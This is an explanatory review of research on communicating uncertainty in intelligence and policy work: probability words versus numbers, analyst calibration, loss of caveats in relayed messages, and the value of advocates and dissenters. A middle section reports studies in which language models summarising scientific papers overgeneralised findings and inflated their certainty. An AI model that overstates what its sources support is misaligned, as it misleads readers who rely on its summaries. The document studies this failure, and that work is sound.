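| Budescu and colleagues, IPCC | 21% | 19% | 30% | not tested |
| Wintle and colleagues, American | 59% | 64% | 82% | not tested |
| Mandel and Irwin, NATO | not tested | 40% | 69% | 69% |

The rows can't be compared with each other because the scales and sentences differ. The IPCC's "likely" means anything above 66 percent, which includes everything that is "very likely". Wintle and colleagues think this overlap confused readers. On average, Budescu's readers put "likely" at 54 percent and "unlikely" at 44 percent. But within each row, providing a separate scale did little or nothing, while putting a range in the sentence helped. Budescu and colleagues later found the same advantage in samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages.

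Wintle and colleagues' main measure was the overlap between each reader's range and the official one, which rose from 32 percent with no scale to 66 percent with brackets. In *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (2021), Mandel and Irwin objected that this measure penalizes precision. A reader who takes a term to mean 45 to 55 percent, when the official range is 40 to 60, scores only 50 percent, even though that reading is consistent with the scale. When Mandel and Irwin recalculated the results with a fairer measure, agreement rose in every format and the advantage of brackets remained.

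These experiments give no reason to keep a probability word alongside a number. A 2016 medical study that Mandel and Irwin cite suggests that adding the word can do harm, because people overestimated the risks of a cancer treatment far more when a word such as "common" accompanied the figure. But some words may be worth keeping. *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise* argues that policy makers need the essential bottom line of an analysis as well as its precise details. A minister may know that the probability of a war is 30 percent without realizing that this is high for a war, and none of the experiments above tested for this kind of understanding.

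All three studies tested members of the public or other volunteers, not ministers. In both newer studies, more numerate people followed the scales more closely, so officials may do better than the participants did. But officials are busy, and someone reading forty pages is unlikely to check the scale more often than a paid volunteer reading a single page.

### What "low confidence" conveys

An analyst who reports "likely, with low confidence" wants the reader to keep the central estimate that "likely" conveys but allow for a wider range around it. Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, tested whether a few dozen intelligence analysts and several hundred other people interpret confidence levels this way. Both groups confused confidence with likelihood. The confidence term affected their central estimates more than the width of their ranges.

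If an officer gives a 60 percent estimate about a longer runway, the commander may take it as 50 percent when it is marked "low confidence" and 70 percent when it is marked "high confidence." The rule that puts confidence and likelihood in separate sentences cannot prevent this if readers combine the two. Analysts also mix them, since Dhami cites earlier work in which American analysts used probability words to express their confidence.

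Friedman and Zeckhauser think the label "confidence" is part of the problem because it covers three different things: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people could disagree about the estimate, and how far new information could move it. In an experiment with national security professionals, each of the three had a different effect on how participants evaluated a high-stakes decision. In a second experiment, people with no experience of assessing uncertainty consistently distinguished the three when making political forecasts.

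Readers who have trouble interpreting "low confidence" may therefore understand the information it summarizes quite well. The officer could write that the estimate is 60 percent, that it is based on the terrain and one untested source, that colleagues' estimates range from 40 to 75 percent, and that a flight next week could change the officer's estimate to 30 or 90 percent.

### The case against numbers

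Many agencies still avoid numbers. In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood in its products. A 2007 National Intelligence Estimate explained that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". Opponents of numbers make several claims, and the evidence supports some better than others.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and rounded the numbers into the categories that common phrases describe, including those recommended to American analysts. The forecasts consistently became less accurate. This is evidence against the objection that numeric probabilities add no useful detail because nobody can tell a 60 percent chance of a coup from a 70 percent one.

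If an analyst makes equal numbers of well-calibrated forecasts at 60 and 80 percent but reports them all as 70 percent, the average squared error rises from 0.20 to 0.21. This small increase would not occur if the difference between 60 and 80 had been noise. Tournament questions have clear answers and deadlines, so it is less certain that the tournament result applies to a question such as whether a regime is "unstable".

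A second fear is that readers will treat a figure as more certain than it is and act too boldly or too soon. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* with a group close to the real audience, 208 students at the US National War College, mostly military officers of about colonel's rank. The students read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents.

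In one version of the rescue case, some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be in a compound in Syria and that, if they were, special forces were "very likely" to bring them out alive. Others read 65 percent and 80 percent instead. Everyone rated their support for acting, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales. Another 199 students on a different military course read only this version, and 1,458 online participants read all three cases.

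Numbers did not raise overall support for acting in any of the samples. Among the 199 officials, support for acting fell from 5.33 to 4.52, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Among the online participants, support for acting fell by 0.45. The effect was much weaker in the War College sample, where average support for acting fell by only 0.10, well within what chance would produce. Only one of the nine scenario versions there showed a significant change. That could be luck, but the version was the rescue at 65 percent, where support fell by 0.92, close to the fall among the 199 officials. These results do not support the fear that numbers make officials rash. Numbers plausibly make officials more cautious, but that conclusion is less secure.

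Friedman and colleagues leave open why numbers had this effect, but the explanation may be simple. They translated "likely" as 65 percent and "unlikely" as 35 percent, the midpoints of those terms' ranges on a seven-step scale. People whom Wintle and colleagues asked about the phrases alone put "likely" at about 75 percent and "unlikely" at about 22 percent. An officer who reads the words that way will think the hostages more likely to be in the compound, and civilian casualties less likely, than an officer who sees the figures. Officers given words would then have good reason to support the raid more, because the odds looked better to them than the researchers intended.

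In a second experiment by Friedman and colleagues, numbers did make people's estimates less accurate. The researchers asked the War College students and 1,561 online participants questions such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Half answered in percentages and half chose among seven phrases. The researchers converted the answers to a common scale and calculated Brier scores, or average squared errors, where lower is better. The students' scores were 14 percent worse with numbers, and the online participants' scores were 11 percent worse.

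The difference came from extreme answers. Someone who is nearly sure but wants to leave some room for doubt may write "95 percent" in one format and "very likely" in the other, although "very likely" is the weaker claim on the scale. Other ways of translating the phrases reduced the officials' gap to 6 or 8 percent, and the gap was no longer significant among participants who scored better than the median. This is the best evidence against using numbers, and it suggests training the weaker estimators before asking them for percentages.

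Fear of blame is harder to test. Analysts may expect a precise figure to count against them when things go wrong, while a vague phrase lets them explain later what they meant. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reports two experiments on how people judge forecasters after the event. When an event that forecasters had called improbable happened, those who had used a number kept more credibility. When it did not happen, those who had used words gained more credibility. For high-probability forecasts, the format made no difference.

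These experiments imply that an analyst who gives a low probability to a war that then breaks out would be judged less harshly for writing "10 percent" than "unlikely". But the volunteers were judging a hypothetical forecaster, and a parliamentary inquiry would be harsher. Vague wording also protects analysts in a way the experiments did not measure, because nobody can score the accuracy of vague forecasts.

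From 2004 to 2011, Alan Barnes encouraged analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit to put a figure out of ten beside their probability words. According to his account, as described by Wintle and colleagues, the analysts resisted at first because they worried that the figures would look like scientific measurements. They grew used to the figures, which made people pay closer attention to the judgements. But the figures appeared only in internal drafts, not in finished reports, so the trial did not test how ministers would react to them.

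### How good the judgement is to begin with

The internal figures also made it possible to check how often the Canadian analysts were right. A clear number is of little use if the analyst is far too confident, and the two largest studies of whether analysts are overconfident seem to contradict each other.

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners at four military colleges. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance were true 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

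Someone who answered "50 percent" to every question would get a Brier score of 0.25. The officials averaged 0.28, and 68 percent of them did worse than 0.25. The statements they rated more likely were true more often, so they had some knowledge, but their overconfidence cancelled out its value. They were also overconfident when they used words, since statements they called "almost certain" were true only 68 percent of the time.

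They also leaned towards believing whatever the question proposed. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to about 100 percent, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110. Analysts asked "Is Iraq building nuclear weapons?" may therefore start out leaning towards yes. Asking them to divide 100 percent among several explanations could reduce this bias.

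Some participants spent about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. They scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for participants who had not read this (lower is better). That is a good improvement for two minutes of reading, but they would still have scored better by answering "50 percent" to every question.

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) studied 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts in Barnes's unit made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. Their forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases, and the Brier score was 0.074. The analysts' stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 13 percentage points, mainly because the analysts were underconfident.

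| | Friedman's survey | Mandel and Barnes's audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged | 1,894 officials, 73% of them serving military | 15 analysts in one Canadian unit |
| What they judged | Set questions, mostly on current facts | Forecasts written for intelligence reports |
| Outside input | None | Review by managers, often advice from colleagues |
| Brier score | 0.280 | 0.074 |
| Main error | Too sure | Not sure enough |

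Barnes had promoted the use of numbers in the unit he was studying, but two experts from outside the unit judged the outcomes. They agreed on 90 percent of the 50 forecasts that both coded. A more serious worry is that Mandel and Barnes excluded about a third of the unit's unconditional forecasts, leaving 1,514, because the outcomes were unclear or the wording, such as "might", was too vague to convert to a number. Giving the vaguely worded forecasts a probability of 50 percent raised the Brier score to 0.097, and a similar correction for unclear outcomes raised it to 0.090, but both scores are still good.

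Easy questions could also explain these results. For example, one of the unit's forecasts gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would launch an offensive war within six months, and most countries do not start a war in any given six months. Mandel and Barnes examined this possibility in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, using a larger set of forecasts that included 2,013 they could score. The analysts were again very well calibrated, and again underconfident. Their key judgements were as accurate as the rest, which would be surprising if they had included many easy predictions just to fill out their reports.

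The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Friedman describes his survey as a test of intuition. The officials answered alone and quickly, on questions that someone else chose and that often lay outside their work. The Canadian analysts wrote about regions they knew, could leave out what they had no basis to judge, and had to defend each figure to a manager.

Part of the contrast also comes from how often each group was right. In Friedman's survey, statements rated at 80 percent were true 55 percent of the time, so someone who attached 80 percent to every answer would look overconfident by 25 points. In a unit that is right 94 percent of the time, the same person would look underconfident by 14 points. As Mandel and Barnes put it in Policy Options, it is difficult to be overconfident when you are correct most of the time.

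That cannot be the whole explanation. Analysts in the Canadian unit were more underconfident on harder forecasts and on those that mattered more to policy, whereas people are usually more overconfident on hard questions. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts who must answer to sceptical managers and readers grow more careful as the stakes rise. This is plausible, but their audit had no comparison group working without review, so it cannot separate the effect of review from the effects of expertise or of analysts choosing their own questions.

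One unit's good record does not show that other agencies forecast well. Friedman summarises Nicholas Miller's study of 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in American National Intelligence Estimates, which found that the judgements were very overconfident at first but improved over time. He also cites Stastny and Lehner's *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018), which covered 99 American forecasts and found them poorly calibrated, overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others. Those forecasts were in words, and readers had to assign the probabilities, so unclear writing as well as poor judgement could have lowered the scores.

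Friedman advises officials to treat "likely" as closer to 60 percent than to 90, in their own thinking and in the advice they receive. That is probably right for a colonel's offhand opinion in a meeting, but it would have made the Canadian unit's forecasts less accurate, because the adjustment that best fitted the unit's record turned a stated 75 percent into 90. Leaders can know which way to adjust only if their organisation has recorded its forecasts and their outcomes, and Mandel and Barnes warn other agencies not to copy their adjustment without such a record.

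## Experiments on summaries and wording

A well-calibrated judgement can lose its stated uncertainty on the way from the analyst to the decision-maker. Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, measured what information is lost when one person tells another. They played people a one-minute spoken forecast about the economy and paid them to pass it on faithfully in a voice message. The forecasts predicted either a rise or a fall, and the speakers either sounded confident and cited good evidence or did not. A second group then heard either an original or a relayed message and reported what they believed. More than 5,000 people took part across all the experiments.

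People who heard the originals could easily tell a strong forecast from a weak one. Relaying removed 91 percent of that difference, but only 34 percent of the difference between a forecast of a rise and a forecast of a fall. It made weak forecasts seem more reliable than they were and strong ones less reliable, by about the same amount, so it also hurts analysts with excellent evidence. In a later version of the paper, Graeber and colleagues estimate that relaying loses more than twice as much information about reliability as about the claim itself, rather than about three times as much.

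Speakers left out reliability because it did not come to mind while they were talking. They could report it accurately when asked afterwards, and they rated it as important as the forecast itself. Lack of time does not explain the omission, since the longest tenth of the relayed messages were about as long as the originals, and fewer than 30 percent of them mentioned reliability. When the recording screen reminded speakers to convey both the claim and its reliability, the gap between the two disappeared. Paying them equally for both, without the reminder, still left losses of about 30 percent for the claim and 70 percent for its reliability. A briefing form with a compulsory line for analytic confidence might therefore achieve more than a general instruction to be faithful.

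### Written summaries

The speakers worked from memory, whereas someone writing a summary can consult the full text. Even so, the executive summary of the 2002 American estimate of Iraq's weapons also left out qualifiers from the full estimate.

Scientific papers usually state their main result several times, which allows a comparison of wording on a large scale. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly 14,149 articles in eight journals stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. The discussion was the most cautious of the three in six of the journals, while the sections differed little in the humanities and social science journals. No person checked the ratings, so the size of the gaps deserves little weight, but a reader who stops at the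 abstract probably gets a bolder claim than the paper makes later.

Language models now write many summaries. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries dropped the limits on whom a result applies to, moved a past finding into the present tense, or turned a finding into advice. In one trial, weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. One model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

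The worst models overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the model and the request. The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and how many of their summaries, contained a broad conclusion of this kind.

| | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
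| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Across the models tested, asking for an accurate summary roughly doubled the odds that it would draw a broad conclusion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, and none of the Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts in how often they drew broad conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may cause it, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this.

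They also compared several models with the experts who summarise medical articles for NEJM Journal Watch. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. If 30 percent of the experts' summaries had contained one, about 68 percent of the models' would have. These experts were writing for other doctors, so a press office might draw broad conclusions more often than they did.

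These findings are limited because Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader conclusions were justified, and a change of tense is often harmless. The models are also old, with the newest dating from early 2025.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and measured expressed certainty directly. The models rewrote single sentences, and another model judged whether each new sentence sounded more or less certain than the original. The table gives the percentage of sentences that became more certain and the percentage that became less certain for the three most capable models.

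| | Science as news: raised | Science as news: lowered | Radiology paraphrase: raised | Radiology paraphrase: lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 31 | 16 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32 | 24 | 17 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50 | 20 | 16 | 3 |

Most of the models in the study raised certainty more often than they lowered it, but GPT-5.4 made science news more tentative. By the same measure, journalists reporting such findings changed the certainty in 24 percent of cases, though they were not following the same instructions. The judging model matched the average human opinion better than a typical person did. People agreed only weakly with one another, so many of the individual changes are debatable.

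Belem and colleagues also had five models, mostly smaller ones, summarise, paraphrase and simplify whole documents. The models changed the certainty of 15 to 25 percent of the claims from academic abstracts, and raised it at least three times as often as they lowered it. In radiology reports, they changed the certainty of only 2 to 5 percent of claims. Radiology reports are the texts in these experiments most like an intelligence assessment, since a professional writes each one about a particular case and has settled ways of expressing doubt. The low figure is encouraging, but Belem and colleagues have not yet properly checked their whole-document method against human readers. None of these experiments used an intelligence estimate or a company's risk report.

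Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20 percent of the radiology sentences when it paraphrased them once, and of 40 percent after it paraphrased its own output five times. An assessment could also come to sound more certain as it passes through several offices that each use a model to shorten it.

No simple precaution works reliably, so someone still has to compare the summary with its source. Telling the models to preserve meaning, add nothing and keep the original certainty cut the changes in news rewriting from 64 to 42 percent of sentences. It removed the lean towards overstatement, but many sentences were still overstated or understated. Findings also differ on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions at the lowest setting, whereas Belem and colleagues found more distortion there. They measured different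 faults in different models, so they may both be right.

Models may also have to turn figures into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models by giving them simulated estimates of an event's probability. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how uncertain the estimate was. They did much worse on uncertainty than on likelihood, even when the prompt supplied the relevant figures. The test was harsh, though. For an event with about an even chance, the typical spread of the estimates ran from under 2 to about 7 percentage points. A sensible writer might have called all of these "highly certain", but the scoring penalised models that left phrases unused.

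### Phrases that point up or down

A summary can preserve the likelihood and still influence the reader, because phrases for the same probability can draw attention to different outcomes. "There is some chance of rain" draws attention to the rain, while "rain is doubtful" draws attention to its absence. Psychologists call this directionality and test for it by asking people to finish a sentence. People finish "there is a chance she will win, because" by writing that she is a strong player, but finish "it is uncertain that she will win, because" by writing about her opponent.

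Teigen and Brun (1999), in *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*, studied how the wording of a probability affects decisions. In an experiment that Teigen (2022) describes in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, people read about Marianne, who was considering a new and controversial treatment for migraine. Nearly all of those told there was "some possibility" that it would help advised her to try it, compared with only a third of those told this was "quite uncertain", although people take both phrases to mean about 30 to 35 percent. Of those who saw only a number, 58 percent recommended the treatment.

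Listeners can be right to react to the phrase, because a speaker who is free to choose it may reveal whether their estimate has risen or fallen. Speakers who have raised an estimate from 30 to 60 percent tend to call the event "probable", and those who have lowered it from 90 to 60 tend to say "not certain". An official probability lexicon removes that choice. An American analyst whose estimate of an attack has just risen from 5 to 25 percent must write "unlikely", and the reader may think the analyst is dismissing the threat rather than warning of it.

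Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, examined the word "unlikely" in eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 481 UK residents read climate forecasts containing either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". They took "unlikely" to mean a slightly higher probability, 24 percent on average compared with 19 percent. But 97 percent of those who read "unlikely" picked a reason why the event would not happen, compared with 20 percent for "a small possibility". Nearly half thought that a scientist who said "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22 percent for the other phrase. When asked to choose a sea-level rise that fitted the statement, 60 percent of the "unlikely" group picked one that no climate model on the graph they were shown had produced, compared with 11 percent of the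 other group.

In another experiment, a plain "10–33%" had much the same effect as "a small probability". It directed attention to the chance that the event would happen, and people inferred more agreement among scientists. Numbers therefore tend to direct attention slightly towards the event happening, though less consistently than words do. The words around a number can also direct attention one way or the other. For example, an officer whose range is 40 to 80 percent could accurately write either "at least 40" or "at most 80".

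In the experiment that included "10–33%", the wording did not affect how concerned people said they were. In a later one, a positive phrase about rising temperatures left people more concerned about climate change than a negative phrase did. The effect on concern is less certain than the effect on interpretation, and neither experiment measured what people would do. Juanchich and colleagues cite a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when a landslide was "unlikely" than when it had "a small probability". Their own experiments tested only members of the public. Officials who read "unlikely" every day may have learned to treat it only as a band on a scale. Teigen cites a study of Chinese and English speakers in which directionality was weaker in a person's second language, so the effect may also differ between native and non-native speakers within an alliance.

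### Whether stated doubt costs the sender trust

Analysts who expect that admitting doubt will make them look incompetent have a reason to leave it out. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this concern in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one version of the first experiment, everyone read that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

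In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They used an estimate that 17 percent of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, with a range of 10 to 34 percent. The table shows how much each kind of statement changed trust on a seven-point scale. An asterisk marks changes that chance could explain.

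| | Trust in the number: range | Trust in the number: words | Trust in the source: range | Trust in the source: words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, first experiment | −0.21* | −1.01 | +0.03* | −0.36 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | −0.15 | −0.26 | −0.06* | −0.12 |

Giving a numerical range slightly reduced people's trust in the number and barely reduced their trust in its source. Saying only that uncertainty exists reduced trust in the number more, but its effect on trust in the source was small and did not appear in every experiment. When van der Bles and colleagues put a range around the unemployment rate in a live BBC News article, the 1,531 readers who answered their questions noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and the statisticians did not fall. Kerr and colleagues also tested projections of future deaths with 2,309 people in the UK,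 and again a range did not detectably reduce trust.

The verbal statement may do worse because it tells people less. The range for unemployment was within 5 percent of the estimate, but someone who reads only "somewhat higher or lower" cannot know that and may reasonably imagine a much larger error. But when van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, people hardly changed their view of how uncertain the number was. A minister shown "40 to 80 percent" may likewise react much as if the range were 55 to 65, unless someone explains that it is wide.

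Kerr and colleagues found no format that increased trust. But an average can hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, describes studies of health risks in which between 25 and 49 percent of people thought ranges suggested honesty and competence, while between 8 and 20 percent thought they suggested dishonesty and incompetence.

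All these experiments concern the margin of error around a statistic. Analytic confidence depends on other things, such as whether a judgment rests on a single untested source, and admitting that it does might harm an agency more. Participants also read one message from a stranger, whereas a minister may deal with the same service for years. Teigen notes that confident speakers seem more expert, but that their confidence backfires once listeners can find out how accurate they were.

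Few of the people in these studies resembled those in a real chain of command. Most readers were members of the public with no decision to defend. The speakers in the relay experiment earned money for passing information on faithfully. The researchers whose papers Thelwall studied come closest to summarisers with a stake, since they need editors and reviewers to accept their work, and in most fields their abstracts were bolder than their discussions. An on-screen reminder helps a briefer who would otherwise forget a caveat, but it will do much less when an official remembers the caveat and would rather the minister did not hear it.

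## Advocates and dissenters: models, experiments and a field trial

An official who keeps a caveat from the minister is arguing for one side, even if nobody gave them that job. The usual remedy is to insist on neutral analysts. Courts in Britain and the United States instead have two lawyers each argue one side, and a judge or jury that did not gather the evidence decides. Several economists and political scientists have asked whether a leader might also learn more from opposing advocates than from neutral analysts.

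### Paying for both sides of the evidence

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason to think so, which has more to do with effort than honesty. In an invented example, a defence minister can expand a missile-defence programme, cut it or leave it alone. Looking for evidence in favour of expansion takes a month, looking for evidence in favour of cuts takes another, and each search succeeds 40 percent of the time. The minister changes the programme only if all the evidence points one way, so it stays as it is if both searches succeed or neither does.

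1. The minister cannot see how hard anybody searched, so rewards have to depend on the decision. A reward for "no change" would pay people for doing nothing, so a lone investigator gets a bonus only if the programme changes.
2. An investigator who makes one search has a 40 percent chance of the bonus. Making both raises the chance only to 48 percent, because a second find cancels the first.
3. To make the second month worth the trouble, the bonus must equal 12.5 months' pay. The investigator then collects six months' pay on average for two months' work. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no bonus would be large enough.
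4. Suppose the minister instead hires two advocates, each of whom gets a bonus only if their own side wins. An advocate who does not search never wins. One who does search wins 24 percent of the time, so a bonus of a little over four months' pay is enough, and the two together cost two months' pay on average.

The minister gets the same evidence for a third of the price. A lone investigator who found evidence on both sides would also be tempted to hide the evidence for one side, because reporting everything would forfeit the bonus.

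The argument depends on a leader who can commit to rewards in advance. In *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) study a leader who cannot. The experts in their model care about the decision for its own sake and may conceal what they find. Each expert searches less when another is also searching, and the leader can do better with one biased expert than with several, even if the others have the opposite bias.

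A different problem is whether advisers who already know the answer will share it. In Krishna and Morgan's *A Model of Expertise* (1999), a leader never gains from consulting a second expert who leans the same way as the first, but does gain from one who leans the opposite way. Adding an adviser can even do harm. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) describes a leader who does best to drop a like-minded adviser, because keeping that adviser would make a better-informed but more biased one less truthful.

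### When a biased adviser says the unexpected

A single biased adviser can also be worth having, as Calvert argued in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985). In an example with invented numbers, a minister is deciding whether to buy a radar system. Buying a good one is worth 1, buying a bad one is worth −1, and not buying is worth 0, so the minister should buy if the system is more than 50 percent likely to be good. The minister can ask a neutral engineer or an air force general who likes new radars. Both say honestly how the system looks to them.

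| | Engineer | General |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a good system | 80% | 99% |
| Recommends a bad system | 20% | 60% |
| Value of the advice if the minister starts at 50% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Value of the advice if the minister starts at 90% | 0 | 0.03 |

A minister with no prior view should ask the engineer. But if the minister already thinks the radar is 90 percent likely to be good, a "no" from the engineer lowers that only to 69 percent. The minister will buy it anyway, so asking the engineer is pointless. A "no" from the general, who hardly ever rejects a good radar, lowers the probability from 90 to 18 percent and stops the purchase.

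Calvert concluded that a rational leader may prefer sources on their side, even when those sources are no easier to consult. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy. A warning from a known supporter of a plan can save a leader from a mistake that voters would punish.

This gives little protection in the same example. The general says "yes" 95 percent of the time, and a yes raises the minister's estimate from 90 to 94 percent. If the original 90 percent was unfounded, the minister will usually become slightly more confident in it. The minister also has to know how often the general says no, because a yes from an adviser who never says no provides no information.

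### Multiple advocacy

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), George proposed that presidents use disagreements between their departments as a source of analysis. He noted that departments disagree partly because each knows different things. If nobody manages the disagreement, the department with the most staff or the best access tends to win, or the departments strike a bargain before the president hears that there was a dispute. Either way, the president loses the information the dispute contained.

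The president therefore has to manage it. Every serious option needs an advocate, from outside the government if necessary. If one side has fewer analysts or less standing than another, the president has to make up the difference. Somebody must also watch for malfunctions, such as advisers agreeing on a shared position beforehand. George wanted that person to run the process without promoting a policy of their own. He thought the system would work only if the president took part and allowed enough time for a real argument, which many crises don't permit.

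There is little good evidence on how well this works. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002), a later review that George co-wrote, reports that such practices had helped uncover avoidable errors, but that governments had applied them too unevenly for easy evaluation.

### What arguing a side does to the advocate

Two experiments suggest that acting as an advocate changes what people think. All these schemes assume that advocates know what they think and then argue for something else.

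For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same four offenders from their files. They led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. The experts scored each offender on two standard instruments: a psychopathy checklist, which leaves a good deal to the scorer's judgement, and the Static-99R, which uses mainly facts such as age and past convictions to predict whether a sex offender will reoffend.

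Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations, which would put a typical prosecution expert above about 80 percent of defence experts scoring the same person. The gaps were smaller on the Static-99R, which leaves less room for judgement. The researchers assigned the sides, so the result cannot come from lawyers picking sympathetic experts, as they may in real trials. Some experts showed no bias, and Murrie told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, that most people in the field try to be objective.

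Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied debaters at international competitions, where the organisers assign each team a side at random. They asked the debaters for factual estimates related to the motion and for their confidence in their position, and paid them for accuracy. The debaters' factual beliefs and confidence both shifted towards their assigned side. Neither an hour of hearing the other side's arguments nor a tenfold increase in the payment for accuracy removed the effect. The shifts were smaller than in earlier laboratory studies, perhaps because experienced debaters are used to arguing either side.

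A president cannot rely on taking an adviser aside and asking for an honest opinion, because arguing a case may have changed that opinion too. Evidence such as a photograph is more robust because it is the same whoever produces it, and Dewatripont and Tirole's case for advocates depends on evidence of that sort. It seems sensible to take documents and arguments from advocates but to get the likelihood from somebody who has not argued the case. Murrie and colleagues' results with two instruments also suggest that it would help to fix in advance how everyone will score the evidence.

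### Assigned dissent and real dissent

An organisation without dissenters can appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the favoured view regardless of their own opinion. The role is attractive because it lets someone criticise the boss's plan without seeming disloyal.

In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested whether an appointed dissenter works as well as a real one. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the design. Each participant discussed a compensation case with what seemed to be three other people, whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Two of the three agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. Depending on the condition, the third also agreed, argued for a high sum because they believed in it, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked them to. Both kinds of dissenter used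 the same arguments.

The participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for the view they already held, while real dissent led people to reconsider. A follow-up experiment varied whether the group knew the devil's advocate's true opinion, and measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with. The real dissenter did better than every version of the devil's advocate.

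De Dreu and Weingart (2003), summarising Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, write that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, describe similar gains for groups over methods in which an expert makes a recommendation and nobody attacks it. These results are consistent with Nemeth's because they compare devil's advocacy with no dissent rather than with sincere dissent. A devil's advocate is probably better than no dissent and worse than a sincere dissenter. De Dreu and Weingart also found that the benefits of disagreement fade quickly as conflict becomes more intense.

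Nemeth's result is a problem for the economists' models, in which the leader must know an adviser's position to interpret the advice. Listeners seem to stop taking a dissenter's arguments seriously once they know the dissenter is only playing a part. A leader can avoid this problem by finding someone who really disagrees and openly saying that they do, as the American government did on a large scale in 1976.

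### Team B

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of business executives, scientists and former officials, believed that the CIA and its partners had been underestimating Soviet nuclear forces. It had evidence for this. The 1964 National Intelligence Estimate forecast 400 to 700 Soviet intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970, but there were 1,371. The 1966 estimate forecast 800 to 1,200 by mid-1976, but there were 1,601. These figures come from "Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities", the historian Raymond Garthoff's chapter in a CIA volume.

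In 1975 the board proposed that outsiders examine the same secret data and write a competing analysis. William Colby, then Director of Central Intelligence, resisted, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. Three outside teams studied missile accuracy, air defence and Soviet strategic objectives, and "Team B" now usually means the third.

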